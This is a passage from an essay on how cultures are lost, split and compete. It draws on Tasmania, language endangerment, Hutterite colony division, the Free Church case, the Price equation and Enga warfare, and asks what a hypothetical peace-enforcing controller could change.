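Tasmania is the best-known case of skills lost in isolation. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia more than ten thousand years ago, and about four thousand people lived there when Europeans arrived. Europeans recorded a toolkit of around two dozen items, far fewer than mainland peoples had. Archaeological evidence shows that Tasmanians had once made bone tools and eaten fish, but stopped doing both several thousand years before European contact.

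In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that isolation itself could have caused the losses. In his model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few people, through luck or a useful mistake, do better. The average change in skill per generation is

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much copies vary. A larger population has more chances of producing somebody who surpasses the master, so skill grows when N is large and declines when it is small. With made-up numbers, if α is nine times β, it takes about 4,550 learners to keep a skill from declining. If α is only seven times β, about 620 are enough. A population of four thousand would therefore keep its easier skills and slowly lose its hardest ones, even if no one in it was any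 less intelligent or careful than people elsewhere.

The anthropologist Dwight Read disputed this. He argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends on their environment, and that population size does not predict it in Tasmania, the Arctic or the Pacific. People facing long winters, when one failed hunt can mean starvation, need more elaborate equipment than people on a mild coast. Some archaeologists think Tasmanians gave up fishing because seals, shellfish and land animals were a better use of their time. Part of the gap may also come from things mainlanders adopted after the sea rose, which Tasmanians had never had. Since wood and hide rarely survive, nobody has a full list of what Tasmanians made before they were cut off.

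Studies elsewhere have not settled the dispute. Derex and colleagues note that some found more complex tools in larger populations, while others found no relation. Henrich's defenders reply that the studies should count everyone who shares knowledge, including trading partners on the next island, and not only the residents of one place. Laboratory experiments generally support them, since larger groups of learners keep and build more complex things.

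The mechanism is plausible even if Tasmania turns out to be a bad example. Among the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers in Congo, researchers recorded knowledge of 32 medicinal plants, but *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports that no single person knew them all. If a few families moved away, the group could lose some of the remedies. A controller could record all 32 more thoroughly than past protectors could have. Someone would still have to learn from the recording how to find a plant in the wet season and how long to boil it.

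### Roads, schools and languages

Languages provide the largest body of evidence on the effects of contact today. Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021), in *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, studied 6,511 languages, more than 90 percent of all those spoken now or in the recent past. They found that 37 percent were losing native speakers or had none left. They then tested 51 possible predictors of endangerment, allowing for the tendency of neighboring and related languages to face similar threats.

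Contact between neighboring languages was not in itself a threat. Languages that bordered or overlapped with many others were less endangered on average, and languages on islands were no safer than the rest. People who regularly deal with several neighboring peoples often learn their languages and keep their own. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Axelrod's model, in which learning a neighbor's language means giving up one's own.

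Two other kinds of contact were associated with endangerment, as languages were in more danger in areas with more roads and in countries where people spent more years at school. Neither result seemed to be a side effect of wealth, since income per head did not predict endangerment. Bromham and colleagues suggest that roads bring outsiders into remote communities and connect those communities to larger towns, where jobs and government use a dominant language. Schools often teach only in the dominant language. It seems that a village can keep its language for centuries beside five other small languages, then lose it within two or three generations of getting a bus service to the city.

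This can happen without force. Parents make a sensible decision when they speak to their children in the language of better-paid jobs, but if every parent in a village does so, the village's language will have no new speakers. However, the study can't show that peaceful contact alone endangered these languages. Its predictors explain about a third of the variation in endangerment, and they describe present conditions, leaving out massacres, punishments for speaking a language, and the removal of children from their parents. Where earlier governments had already forced most families to give up their language, a new road may only be completing the loss.

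Unless more children are taught endangered languages, Bromham and colleagues expect the rate of language loss to at least triple within forty years, and more than 1,500 languages to lose their last native speakers by the end of the century. Whether children learn a language explains why Neko, in Papua New Guinea, is not endangered with only hundreds of speakers, while Domari is endangered with more than a quarter of a million. Teaching in both the local and national languages can help, and research suggests that pupils taught this way do better overall without falling behind in the national language. Laws that merely permit such lessons were not associated with lower endangerment, probably because many governments pass them and then don't train the teachers.

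Losing a language does not always end a culture, as the Irish case shows, but it removes one of the clearest differences between peoples, along with songs, jokes and arguments that don't translate.

### Less difference between societies, more choice within them

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that people who mourn these losses often count only one kind of diversity. In *Creative Destruction* (2002), he distinguished diversity between societies from diversity within them, and argued that trade tends to reduce the first while increasing the second. Suppose two towns each have three kinds of music, with no overlap. Once they trade, both have all six. A traveler between them would hear nothing new, but residents of each town have twice as many kinds to choose from. If two of the six later lose their audience, each town still has four, one more than before they traded, although the world has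 lost two.

Cowen also pointed out that trade produced many of the traditions people now want to protect from it. Trinidad's steel bands made their instruments from discarded oil drums. Navajo weavers took designs from Spanish blankets and used imported yarn. A protector who had shielded the Navajo from outside influence in 1800 would have prevented much of the weaving that collectors now value as distinctively Navajo.

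Cowen's argument works best for things people can add to what they already have, as Waldron's San Franciscan does when he eats Chinese food and listens to Verdi. It works less well for rules about marriage or land, because few people can live by two sets of them. Cowen conceded part of this. He thought contact could wear away a society's ethos, the shared outlook that gives its art a particular character, and could set off a burst of creativity while weakening the way of life that fed it. A protector who judged a new road during that burst would be far too optimistic about its effects.

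Economists have since begun to measure diversity within societies separately from diversity between them. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, do this using folklore, music and surveys of values. Their evidence suggests that societies descended from more diverse prehistoric populations are still more diverse internally, so trade is not the only source of variety within a society. A controller told to "maximize cultural diversity" would have to know which kind was meant, because closing borders could preserve differences between societies, while opening them could increase variety within each one.

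### What a controller could adjust

A controller could set the price of travel, choose which languages schools use, and decide whether outsiders may settle in a valley and whether a road reaches it. It could also copy the Montpellier experiment by keeping peoples apart for a generation before arranging visits. It could not choose what people would adopt from those visits, and they might copy their hosts' hairstyles but not their irrigation system.

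There is also no single right amount of contact. In the model of 600 people, the best number of groups depended on how much new inventions relied on mixing, which presumably differs between vaccines and wedding songs. It is hard to set different levels of contact for each, because the nurse who brings the vaccine also brings a phone with music on it. The effects of contact may also come suddenly. In the simulations of *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, people with few connections kept many different traits, but once they had about five connections each, they switched abruptly to being very good at a few. An official who raised contact a little each year might see almost no change for decades, then a large change all at once.

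Imposed isolation is a different problem because somebody has to keep people in. Axelrod observed that rulers can slow the loss of differences by cutting their citizens off from outsiders, but that even the governments of Burma and North Korea had second thoughts about the drawbacks. A rule that keeps outsiders away is easier to defend. India forbids anyone to approach North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have shot arrows at visitors, and since 1987 Brazil's general policy has been not to seek out isolated peoples in the Amazon. Such rules prevent epidemics and respect what the people seem to want. But the people cannot know what they are refusing, and no outsider can correct that without ending the isolation.

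Peace would increase contact between cultures even if the controller preferred to leave it alone. Traders would no longer need armed escorts, closed borders would have less purpose, and buses would reach a mountain village that had kept its language partly because bandits kept outsiders away. Declining to interfere would mostly favor the dominant languages, since they would start with a large advantage. The controller would also be in contact with everyone. Axelrod suggested modeling broadcasting as a common message that reaches every village in addition to the influence of its neighbors. A controller that dealt with all peoples in the same few languages would have a similar influence, on top of the effects AI systems already have on how people write and think.

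Letting each village vote on its own road avoids some of this. Many would vote for it, with good reason, because it leads to the hospital. The voters' grandchildren would grow up with the road and might well speak the language used at the hospital, but they would have had no vote on either change.

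## How cultures split and found new groups

Most new cultures begin when an old one divides, though some come from mixing between peoples, as the Métis of western Canada did. A controller that protected existing cultures but prevented them from dividing could therefore do little more than slow a decline. Suppose the world has 6,000 cultures and loses 1 percent of them every decade. After a thousand years, about 2,200 would remain. If the controller halved the rate of loss, about 3,600 would remain, and the number would still be falling. To stay at 6,000 with the original rate of loss, the world would need about 60 new cultures a decade.

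In a schism, both sides claim the original group's tradition. In a secession, part of a group withdraws from the authority of the rest, usually taking territory with it, and it may have no interest in the old name. Groups can also split gradually, without anyone deciding to. Latin speakers in Spain and Romania lost touch, and their speech diverged until, after some centuries, they could not understand one another.

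The gradual separation of cultures depends on distance, so it would become rarer in a peaceful world with many roads and phones. New cultures would then have to come mainly from schism and secession, which people notice and quarrel over. Proposals such as Robert Nozick's framework for utopia and Scott Alexander's Archipelago assume that people will be able to found new communities this way.

### Becoming different from the neighbors

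Groups can also grow apart while in close contact. In the 1930s the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who worked among the Iatmul people of New Guinea, coined the word "schismogenesis" for a process in which people become more different by reacting to each other. He described two forms. In the symmetrical form, both sides try to outdo each other at the same behavior, as when one clan's boasting provokes louder boasting from another. In the complementary form, the two sides behave in opposite ways, as when one becomes more domineering while the other becomes more submissive. Bateson thought that either form would eventually break a society apart unless something restrained it.

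Noah Webster's campaign for American spelling is a mild example. Americans had no trouble reading British books, but Webster wanted "a system of our own, in language as well as government".

The Norwegian anthropologist Fredrik Barth explained how groups stay separate when people and customs keep crossing between them. In *Ethnic Groups and Boundaries* (1969), he argued that anthropologists should study the boundary between groups more than the "cultural stuff" inside it. In one chapter, Gunnar Haaland describes Fur farmers in Darfur, in western Sudan, who built up herds of cattle. Some left their villages to live as nomads among the Baggara Arabs, and in time others treated them as Baggara. The boundary survived despite these moves because people still knew how a Fur and a Baggara were supposed to live.

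If Barth is right, a controller would not need to keep two groups apart for both to survive. Amish churches that have split from one another often stay in the same district. Religion Watch's *Findings & Footnotes* (2025) describes settlements where several Amish and Mennonite groups share businesses and other resources while still disagreeing. But a boundary can persist between groups that live almost the same way, so a split does not guarantee a new culture.

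### Bursts of new words

Languages provide some evidence that splitting speeds up change. *Languages Evolve in Punctuational Bursts* (Atkinson, Meade and colleagues, 2008) used family trees of languages built from basic vocabulary. On such a tree, the distance from the root to a living language measures how many words its speakers and their ancestors have replaced. Lines that had split more often had replaced more words, which would not be expected if words changed at a steady rate. The pattern remained after the researchers corrected for a known flaw in tree-building that can create it.

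They attributed 31 percent of the vocabulary differences among Bantu languages to bursts of change around the time languages split, compared with 21 percent among Indo-European languages and 9.5 percent among Austronesian ones. The share was about 33 percent for the Polynesian languages, a branch of Austronesian.

Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life*, tested the idea again with a newer collection of 161 living and ancient Indo-European languages. Their method builds the tree and estimates the bursts together, and it allows for splits that left only one surviving branch. They estimated that 24 percent of change happened at splits, close to the earlier figure. Each split changed only about one item in 700, but there were many splits.

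Other researchers differ on how general the pattern is. *Contrasting modes of cultural evolution*, a 2025 study of languages and looms in the Kra-Dai family of Southeast Asia and southern China, found bursts of change in weaving technology but treated basic vocabulary as changing gradually. *Abstract Profiles of Structural Stability Point to Universal Tendencies* (2012) suggested that bursts might explain about half of all change in grammar and other structural features of language. That estimate came from a simpler method, and in some language families the relation was reversed.

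Atkinson and colleagues offered two explanations for the bursts. A new language may begin with a few founders who have unusual habits, or its speakers may deliberately change their words to distinguish themselves from a rival group, as Bateson would expect. A controller could allow groups to distinguish themselves this way anywhere. The effect of a few founders is harder to reproduce, because the Polynesians who sailed to new islands often found them uninhabited, and almost no such places are left. We also can't tell from the data which of these splits were peaceful.

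### How a Hutterite colony divides

The Hutterites, a Christian group that dates from 1528 and holds property in common, routinely divide their colonies. Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies* (2026) reports 58,392 Hutterites in 544 North American colonies, nearly three-quarters of them in Canada. When a colony approaches 150 people, it starts planning a new one, and about half the members eventually move there. The Lehrerleut, one of the three main branches, cast lots to decide who goes, while the other branches decide by discussion.

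One reason colonies divide is a shortage of jobs. According to Peaceful Societies, a website about peoples with little violence, most men over thirty in a mature colony hold the important positions for life, and younger men have no prospect of promotion. Dividing creates openings for them because the new colony needs its own managers.

Members of a colony do most of the work of founding a new one before anyone moves. In 2013 Peaceful Societies described the preparations at Valley View, an Alberta colony of about 120 people. The colony had a 3,000-acre site a few miles away, where a few members had been running a metalworking plant for seven years. It planned to build a chicken barn there next, and then houses. After half the colony had moved, the new community would elect its own spiritual leader.

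Alberti (2014), in *Modeling Group Size and Scalar Stress by Logistic Regression*, used older figures on Hutterite colonies to estimate when a group becomes too large to get along. Colonies usually divided at 150 to 175 people, and most of the resulting halves had fewer than 100. His model puts the threshold for serious strain at 127 people. This is just the size that best separates colonies about to divide from those that have just divided, so it is less meaningful than it seems. The Hutterites also expect to divide at around 150, so the figures reflect their policy as well as how much strain they tolerate.

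Planned division has kept the Hutterites' communities small and mostly on good terms, but a daughter colony has the same faith, the same leadership structure and much the same floor plan as its parent. The latest new branch formed in 1992, when the Schmiedeleut, another of the three branches, divided in a quarrel over their elder, Jacob Kleinsasser. His opponents accused him of misusing church funds, among other things. *The Schmiedeleut Split*, an account sympathetic to his side, says that the two groups shunned each other and that the dispute divided families and forced some colonies to split before they were ready. His group asked for forgiveness in 2019, and many colonies have since made peace, though the leaders have not.

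### Forty miles apart

A government can stop even the most orderly division without banning it. *A Bill Respecting Lands in the Province Held as Communal Property* (Legislative Assembly of Alberta, 1947) barred existing colonies from adding to the land they had held in March 1944. A new colony could own no more than 6,400 acres, and none of its land could lie within forty miles of another colony. Valley View's new site would have been illegal because it was only about ten miles from the old one.

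The bill contained nothing about doctrine. But History of Rights, a website on Canadian human rights, reports that two provincial committees looked for ways to assimilate the Hutterites, whom many neighbors accused of refusing to fit in. The province moved to drop the forty-mile rule in 1960, but colonies still needed official permission to buy land. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Communal Properties Act Case*, the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously upheld the law, ruling that it concerned property and not religion. The law stayed in force until 1973.

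Some Alberta colonies got around the law by founding their daughter colonies in Saskatchewan or Montana. A controller's planning rules would apply there too.

### Who owned the Free Church

In 1843 about a third of the ministers of the Church of Scotland walked out, mainly because landowners could choose a parish's minister against the congregation's wishes. They founded the Free Church of Scotland and paid for new buildings with supporters' donations. They still believed the state should support a national church, but not the one they had left.

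By 1900 most of the Free Church no longer insisted on this, and it voted to unite with the United Presbyterians, who opposed state support on principle. A minority refused. *Christian Doctrine and Judicial Review* (Cranmer, 2002) quotes a Free Church history in which members of the minority arrive at their assembly hall the next day to find the gates locked and two policemen on guard. The minority sued for all the old church's property and lost twice in Scotland. In 1904 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for them by five votes to two, which gave about thirty congregations the property of a church of more than a thousand.

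Lord Halsbury, who led the majority, said that the court had no opinion on whether a doctrine was sound. Donors had given money for a church with certain principles. Their successors could change their own beliefs but had no right to change what the money was for. Those who had changed their beliefs had therefore left the church, however many they were. Lord Macnaghten, dissenting, asked whether the Free Church had been from birth "a dead branch and not a living Church". Getzler (2013) explains in *Faith, Trust, and Charity* that the court reached its result through ordinary trust law, without any judge trying to impose his own theology.

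The winners could not use most of what they had won. While they were evicting the other side from its churches, the UK Parliament passed the *Churches (Scotland) Act, 1905*, which gave five commissioners the power to divide the property in a "fair and equitable" way and barred the courts from reviewing their orders. The minority got a local church building if it had at least a third of the eligible members. In a congregation of 300, 100 people could keep the building and the other 200 would have to leave. The commissioners could make exceptions, such as where several churches stood close together. Only people who had belonged on October 30, 1900, just before the union, counted, so neither side could gain by recruiting afterwards.

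American courts would probably have decided the original case the other way and left the people who had refused to change with nothing. In *Watson v. Jones* (1872), the US Supreme Court told judges to accept the decision of a church's own highest body or, if it had none, of the majority.

### One shrine and two claimants

A hypothetical people of 40,000 live in a single valley, with one shrine and 20,000 hectares of farmland that they own in common. Their priests have always come from one family. A reform movement wants priests to be elected, and after years of argument 16,000 people form the New Rite, while 24,000 stay with the Old Rite. Both groups say they are the true heirs of the valley's founders, and both claim the shrine, the land and the people's name. The controller will not let them fight, so it has to decide what happens instead.

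| Decision | Possible rule | Side that gains |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the shrine and the land? | Those who keep the founders' teaching | Old Rite, even if it later shrinks to a few hundred people |
| | Those who control the existing council | Old Rite, which has the majority |
| | Everyone, in equal shares | New Rite, which leaves with 8,000 hectares |
| Who is recognized as the people? | The body already on the register | Old Rite |
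| | Any group that applies | New Rite, and the next group that wants to leave |
| Where may newcomers settle? | Where the existing landholders agree | Old Rite |
| | Wherever they like | New Rite, if it is attracting converts |

If the controller only kept the peace and decided nothing else, the Old Rite would win, because it has the keys to the shrine and its council assigns the fields. In the past, the Old Rite might have offered the New Rite a compromise to avoid a civil war, but it has less reason to do so once war is impossible. A ban on violence therefore favors whoever controls the property when the ban begins, unless some other rule gives the breakaway group a claim.

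Equal shares correct this, but if any group can leave with its share of the land, a few rich families might invent a doctrinal difference to take the best fields. The controller could require a minimum group size or a waiting period, though either would make it harder for sincere dissenters to leave.

The controller can't determine from history or philosophy which side is the real people. On Patten's lineage account, both sides continue the old culture, just as French and French-Canadian culture both continued an older one. The claim to the name is therefore the easiest to settle, because both sides can use it with an added word. Some ministers did this when they left the Free Church in 2000 and called themselves the Free Church of Scotland (Continuing). A single seat on a regional council is harder to share, but the controller could divide the seat's votes by population.

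The shrine is the hardest case because a building elsewhere could not replace it. The two rites could use it on alternate days, but sharing a holy place can make it very difficult to change. At the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem, several Christian churches follow an arrangement that Ottoman decrees confirmed in the 1850s, and none may alter a shared part without the others' consent. A wooden ladder has stood on a ledge above the entrance since at least the eighteenth century, mostly because nobody has clear authority to remove it. Despite the arrangement, Greek and Armenian monks fought there in 2008.

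The valley's people could also have agreed on terms for a split before they quarreled. Lord Eldon, in an earlier ruling that Halsbury relied on, said that a court would follow a trust deed that provided for a schism. The controller could enforce such terms without inventing its own, and the Hutterites show that a people can live by such terms for generations. But few founders expect their followers to fall out, and terms written in one century may work badly in the next.

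### Splitting without violence

Cultures can keep splitting under an enforced peace, and in some ways peace would help, because a breakaway group of 16,000 would no longer need an army. The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore have argued that people accept large states partly for protection, so a safer world should have more states, and smaller ones.

Splitting can also prevent violence. *Managing the stresses of group-living in the transition to village life* finds that homicide rises steeply with group size among hunter-gatherers, and suggests this is a main reason they live in small, scattered groups. Larger communities can hold together if they have institutions for handling conflict, but a controller that kept unhappy groups together to maintain order might cause more fighting.

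Splitting is easiest when the departing group can buy or build what it needs, as Valley View did with its barns and houses. It is hard when both sides need the same sacred place, when all the good land nearby has an owner, or when an authority recognizes only one group. A controller could help by recognizing more groups and by setting land aside for groups that don't yet exist, although the people already farming that land would have reason to object.

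When a culture splits, children are harder to provide for than adults. A new culture lasts only if its members raise the next generation, and in a valley of 40,000 many families would have one parent in each rite. If the controller left these children where they were living, most would probably grow up among the larger group. If it let them choose at sixteen, they would already have grown up in one household or the other, which would probably influence their choice.

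## Competition between cultures, with and without war

The Old Rite and the New Rite would keep competing even after a controller had settled who may use the shrine on which day. Each would want converts, marriage partners and children who stay, and in a hundred years one might be ten times the size of the other without any fighting. Researchers call this cultural group selection, in which norms spread because the groups that hold them survive, grow, attract members or are imitated more than other groups.

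Charles Darwin had an early version of the idea. He wrote that a tribe whose members were loyal, brave and ready to help one another would defeat most other tribes in war. If fighting made societies cooperative and weeded out norms that worked badly, a lasting peace might remove a process that cultures need.

### Six ways for norms to spread

War is only one of the ways in which a group can gain on its neighbors.

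| Channel | What happens | Example | Under a ban on violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | Winners absorb the losers or impose their own ways on them | The Nuer of southern Sudan absorbed many of the Dinka they defeated | Stops |
| Extinction and dispersal | A group breaks up and its members join others | Clans in highland New Guinea that lost wars | Mostly stops, though debt or crop failure can still break up a group |
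| Imitation | People copy groups that seem to do well | British and American firms copied German research laboratories | Continues |
| Migration | People move to a group where life is better and take up its ways | More than 2.5 million East Germans went west between 1949 and 1961 | Continues where borders are open |
| Conversion | A group persuades outsiders to join | Evangelical churches in twentieth-century Latin America | Continues where people may preach |
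| Birth rates | A group raises more children, who stay | The Old Order Amish | Continues |

Peaceful competition can change a society a great deal. Some Protestant churches in the United States grew during the twentieth century while others shrank. In 2001, the sociologists Michael Hout, Andrew Greeley and Melissa Wilde found that differences in birth rates explained most of the shift and that conversion mattered less.

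But peace doesn't guarantee that these channels stay open. East Germany stopped the migration to the west in 1961 by building a wall, and a controller could do the same to keep order.

### The Price equation

In 1970, the geneticist George Price published an equation that separates competition between groups from changes within them. Suppose two villages, North and South, each have 1,000 people. In North, 80 percent of people help repair the shared irrigation canals, and in South 20 percent do, so the overall share is 50 percent. People who skip the work have more time for their own fields, and some of their neighbors copy them, so the share who help falls by two percentage points in each village in a generation.

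If both villages grow equally, the overall share falls to 48 percent. But suppose North's better canals let its population grow by 10 percent while South's stays the same. North now has 1,100 people, of whom 78 percent, or 858, help with the canals. Adding South's 180 helpers makes 1,038 out of 2,100, or 49.4 percent. If North grows by 20 percent instead, the total is 1,116 out of 2,200, or 50.7 percent, so the norm has become more common overall even though it has become less common in each village.

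For groups that start out equal in size, the equation is

w̄Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(wΔp)

Here p is the share of a group that follows the norm, Δp is the change in that share within the group, and w is the group's growth factor, so 1.1 means the group grew by 10 percent. A bar over a symbol means the average for the whole population. The covariance, Cov(w, p), measures competition between groups, and it is positive when groups with a larger share of followers grow faster. E(wΔp) is the average change within groups, with more weight on groups that grew more.

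| | North grows 10% more | North grows 20% more |
|---|---|---|
| Between groups, Cov(w, p) | +0.015 | +0.030 |
| Within groups, E(wΔp) | −0.021 | −0.022 |
| Sum | −0.006 | +0.008 |
| Sum divided by average growth | −0.6 points | +0.7 points |
| New overall share | 49.4% | 50.7% |

The two effects cancel when North grows about 14 percent more than South.

The result is the same whether North's 200 extra people are children, converts, refugees or captives, as long as they help with the canals as often as everyone else in North. If they are immigrants who never help, the overall share falls to 43.6 percent, so migration spreads a group's norms only when newcomers adopt them.

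The result depends on how different the villages are. If 55 percent of people helped in North and 45 percent in South, North would have to grow by 133 percent more than South to keep the overall share at half. Researchers measure such differences with F_ST, the fraction of all variation that lies between groups. It is 0.36 for the original villages and 0.01 for the more similar pair. Surveys of nations, religions and small ethnic or political groups have given values above 0.01 for many norms and above 0.6 for a few. Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath found in 2009 that neighboring peoples differ about ten times as much in culture as in genes, which helps explain why competition between groups could shape norms even if it had little effect on genes.

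Competition also reduces the differences between groups that it depends on. If North kept growing by 20 percent a generation and the norm kept losing two percentage points in each village, the norm's overall share would peak at about 53 percent after six generations and fall below half by the thirteenth. By then more than nine people in ten would live in North, so its faster growth could do little to raise the overall share. The norm lasts only if something inside the groups supports it, such as fines for people who skip the work, or if new and different villages keep forming. Competition therefore depends on the splitting of groups described in the last section.

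The example also suggests that a controller could do the most damage by promising that no culture will ever shrink and subsidizing whichever one is falling behind. A ban on war removes some causes of unequal growth, but this guarantee would remove them all. The canal norm would then decline by two points every generation until nobody repaired the canals.

### How often clans died in New Guinea

In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson investigated whether real groups die out often enough for this kind of selection to matter. They used ethnographers' records from New Guinea, where many people remembered life before colonial government. As Turchin reports in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, they calculated that 18 percent of clans among the Mae Enga, a highland people, disappeared in each 25-year generation. At that rate, if nobody founded new clans, half would be gone in less than ninety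 years. Rates among other New Guinea peoples ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 percent, with a median of 16.7.

A clan could disappear without most of its members dying. Typically it lost a war to a neighbor, and the survivors scattered to other clans where they had relatives.

From these rates, Soltis and his colleagues estimated that a norm that benefits groups would need 500 to 1,000 years, or 20 to 40 generations, to spread through most of a population of groups. That is fast enough to help explain how societies became larger and more complex over the past ten thousand years, but much too slow to explain most of the changes that historians write about. Slavery, for example, lost its legal standing in most of the world in about 150 years. Boyd and Richerson later used a model to show that norms can spread much faster when people copy successful neighbors, which doesn't require war or deaths.

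The New Guinea figures come from a handful of societies and rely partly on old people's memories. They also cover clans, which are small. Most of a clan's neighbors spoke its language and shared most of its customs, so few customs disappeared when a clan dispersed.

### War and the size of societies

Turchin, who looks for general patterns in historical data, argues that warfare was the main cause of the growth of large states. In 2020 he, Thomas Currie and colleagues tested several explanations against 3,000 years of history in Africa, Europe and Asia. Large societies were more common where people had farmed for longer and in places closer to the Eurasian steppe, whose mounted warriors made war more intense. They were not more common on land with more potential for productive farming. In 2022, Turchin and another team reached a similar result using Seshat, a database of past societies. Of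 the many factors they compared, agriculture and military technology, especially cavalry and iron weapons, best predicted later growth in the size and complexity of states.

These tests measure war indirectly. Horses, trade goods and religions also spread across the steppe, so places near it differed from remote ones in more than the danger of attack. The Seshat data also has gaps, because historians know far more about some early societies than others. In 2021 *Nature* retracted a paper on religion that used the data, by many of the same researchers, after critics showed that its result depended on treating missing evidence as evidence of absence. The retraction doesn't refute the work on warfare, but the same problem could affect any study that uses Seshat.

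Audiences often cite New Guinea as a counterexample to Turchin. Farming there is almost as old as in the Middle East, and the anthropologist Mervyn Meggitt estimated that 35 percent of Mae Enga men died in war, yet no states formed. Turchin answers that the wars were too small in scale. Mountains and forest kept them local, between clans of the same people, so clans often died out but whole peoples almost never did. His evidence is that New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, and conquest by one people would have left far fewer. On the open steppe, by contrast, successive groups of peoples spread their languages over thousands of kilometers and eliminated the languages already there.

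This answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because defenders can always say that a region with much war and no state had wars that were too small. New Guinea may instead have had no state because its population was small, or because its root crops are harder for a government to find and tax than stored grain. War may also be necessary but not sufficient for large states to form.

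If Turchin is right, clan wars in New Guinea involved very little competition between whole cultures and did little to improve them, so a controller that stopped all of those wars would have removed little of that competition. It would have removed much more by stopping wars between peoples on the steppe, where such competition had destroyed much of the region's cultural variety.

### The Enga under an imposed peace

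Australia stopped the fighting among the Enga, which provides some evidence of what happens when an outside power imposes peace. The Enga are several hundred thousand people in about 110 tribes, each with six or seven clans of 350 to 1,000 members. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner has studied them since 1985. In *Toward peace* (2012), she and Nitze Pupu, an Enga law graduate, examined precolonial warfare, 501 recent wars and 129 customary court sessions.

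Traders brought the sweet potato to the Enga about 350 years ago. According to the University of Utah's *How Tribal Courts Can End War* (2012), the crop let people raise many more pigs and set off severe wars and migrations to fertile land. In about 1850 the Enga began to end wars by paying compensation to their enemies, mostly in pigs. The Tee grew out of such payments, as a chain of ceremonial exchanges that eventually linked 60,000 people and moved hundreds of thousands of pigs. All this happened before any European arrived.

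War and exchange depended on each other. In Live Science's *Old Traditions Ease Tribes' Modern Warfare*, Wiessner explains that clans fought partly to stay evenly matched, which kept the exchanges going. A clan that nobody feared could not expect fair treatment from its exchange partners. *Historical Ethnography of the Enga Economy of Papua New Guinea* (Wiessner, Tumu and Pupu, 2024) describes the Great Ceremonial Wars, which were nearly tournaments. Whole tribes fought at an agreed place, took no land, and held enormous exchanges afterwards. Enga leaders gave these wars up around 1940, while the colonial government still had little control over the region, and put their efforts into the Tee.

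Australian officials took control in the 1950s, kept the peace with armed patrols and moved disputes into courts. Enga traditions declined. The Tee exchange survived about two decades of imposed peace, though perhaps in a weakened form. The last great Tee took place in 1978 and 1979, after Papua New Guinea had become independent and several years after clans had started fighting again. These dates don't support the idea that the Tee ended because the wars had stopped, or Live Science's listing of it among the traditions that ended under colonial rule. Money, missions and schools arrived with the patrols, and nobody can now separate their effects from those of the peace.

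*The End of War in Papua New Guinea* (2014) describes a few decades of peace in the highlands, then a sudden return of tribal fighting in the mid-to-late 1970s. At first the Enga still used bows and arrows, and Wiessner remembers taking her lunch up a hill to watch. In 1990 some young men adopted shotguns and military rifles, which clans had earlier refused to use because they feared a massacre. Clans hired gunmen known as "Rambos". When one elder tried to settle a conflict in the old way, armed youths told him that his day had come and gone. Between 1991 and 2010 the wars killed 4,816 people.

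| Period | Average deaths per war |
|---|---|
| Before colonial rule | 3.7 |
| 1991–1995 | 19 |
| 1996–2000 | 17 |
| 2001–2005 | 10 |
| 2006–2010 | 5 |

The number of wars kept rising until about 2009, but people ended each one much sooner. Wiessner gives three reasons: the Enga were exhausted and many had lost their land, most were Christians and could appeal to their faith, and they had village courts. The national government had created these courts in 1974 and told the elected magistrates to apply custom, with little further direction. The magistrates revived the principle of compensation. They also sent a quarter of the fighters home to drink Coca-Cola with the enemy, which replaced the traditional sharing of sugar cane to make peace. About 98 percent of their cases ended in an order for compensation, a settlement or an agreement to negotiate. In the state's district courts, 10 percent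 ended in a fine or jail, and the rest collapsed or moved to the customary courts.

The recovery was incomplete. Wiessner and Pupu warned that quarrels over natural resources could start a new round of wars. In February 2024, an ambush and the battle around it killed dozens of people in Enga's Wapenamanda district. PINA's *More than 60 bodies recovered from PNG* (2024) called on the government to act quickly. In *Does extreme rainfall trigger tribal violence in PNG?*, O'Regan (2026) examined violence from 1980 to 2024 and found a cluster near the Porgera gold mine, where people have long disputed land and royalties. This August, Enga's governor, Sir Peter Ipatas, backed a national gun amnesty, as Dumavi (2026) reports in *IPATAS BACKS GUN AMNESTY IN ENGA PROVINCE*.

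The Enga built some of their most impressive institutions to end wars. *Collective Action for War and for Peace* (Wiessner 2019) compares organizing a war with organizing a peace, which requires appeals to people's interests, emotions and rituals. Under the patrols, Enga leaders had less need to practice large-scale peacemaking. A controller that settled every quarrel itself could leave a people with no one who knew how to do so, and nobody would notice the loss while the controller lasted. The village courts suggest a better arrangement, in which the outside power stops the shooting and leaves the settlement to local magistrates. These courts do not justify allowing war, since the Enga would gladly have had them without the 4,816 deaths.

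### Hanson's cultural drift

Robin Hanson believes that a peaceful and connected world has broken the process that made humanity successful. In *Our Big Oops* he compares culture to a car on a winding road. The driver can cope with some bumps and some steering delay, but if the road gets rougher while the steering gets worse, the car leaves the road.

He limits the argument to norms, status markers and other habits that a person can't easily change alone. Technology and business practices are doing well, in his view, because firms and individuals can try new ones and drop those that fail. A couple who want to marry at eighteen and have seven children, however, will find that schools, employers and friends all expect something else. For habits of this shared kind, he argues as follows:

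1. Variety has collapsed. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures. Nation-states reduced them to a few hundred, and a single worldwide elite culture now dominates those.
2. Selection has weakened. War, famine and disease used to finish off cultures with bad norms, but with health, wealth and peace "cultures hardly ever die anymore". Differences in birth rates are the main pressure left, and they take centuries to have an effect.
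3. Change has sped up. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, so norms must adjust faster than ever. Meanwhile, people admire activists who change norms for reasons mostly unrelated to whether the new ones work.
4. Norms are therefore drifting into maladaptation, meaning that the groups that hold them will shrink and disappear.

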